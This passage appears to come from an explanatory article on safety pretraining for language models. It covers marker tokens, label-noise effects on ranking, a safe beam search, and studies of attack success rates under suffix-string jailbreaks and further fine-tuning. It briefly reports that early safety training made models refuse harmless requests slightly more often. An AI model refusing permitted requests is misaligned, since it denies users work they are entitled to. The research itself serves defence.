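| 0% | 0% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.30% |
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.75% |

As long as the flip rate is below one half, a riskier candidate still has a higher marker probability, which is the ranking result of Menon and colleagues. So an ideal model would discard the same half as it would with clean tags. Blanchard and colleagues add that every cutoff on the clean odds matches some other cutoff on the noisy odds. Random errors therefore require adjusting a rule that stops at a fixed marker probability, but not one that discards the worst half.

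Real models estimate these probabilities imperfectly, and label errors make the estimates harder to tell apart. A candidate with a 2% chance of being bad has twice the marker probability of one with a 1% chance when labels are correct, but only 1.15 times as much when 5% of labels are flipped. An ideal model would also treat the absence of markers as a sign of safety. An unsafe text of 100 tokens has only a 0.6% chance of containing none, so the marker probability should fall as unmarked text gets longer. For candidates of equal length, this lowers every probability without changing their order, but it shrinks the differences further.

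The search also always keeps half the candidates, even if all of them are bad, and the model ranks veiled insults as safe if the classifiers missed them in training. Maini and colleagues tried to avoid such misses by taking the higher of two classifiers' scores, accepting more false alarms. This works better for a marker than for a bad tag used to generate text, because false alarms mostly raise the lowest marker probabilities without changing the ranking.

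Their ablations measured how often attacks succeeded after harmless further training on school mathematics. Rewriting unsafe text and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The full method, with the marker and the search, lowered it to 8.4%. When they introduced the marker only during instruction tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, the rate was about 30%. They also tried the marker at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% worked best. They didn't vary the accuracy of the labels, so their results don't test the derived prediction about ranking.

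### When to start

In a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten, refusal and marked text at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and used only safe text before that point.

The best time to start depended on how the model generated text. With Safe Beam Search, starting at once gave the lowest attack success rates in most tests. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave safer models. Models that never saw the new data were the least safe right after pretraining. Sam and colleagues suggest that the search depends on a strong link between the marker and unsafe text, which more training reinforces. In support of this, a simple classifier separated safe from unsafe text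 most easily when it used the internal activations of models that had the marker from the start.

In one test, against attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the request, the search instead worked much better in models that started after 20% or 60%. An early start also made the models with the search refuse harmless requests slightly more often, though they answered the rest more helpfully.

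A developer who plans to steer with the marker has reason to include it from the start of training. Korbak and colleagues' better results with tags throughout training also suggest this. Models that start earlier also see more of the new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of new data, so quantity alone can't explain their results.
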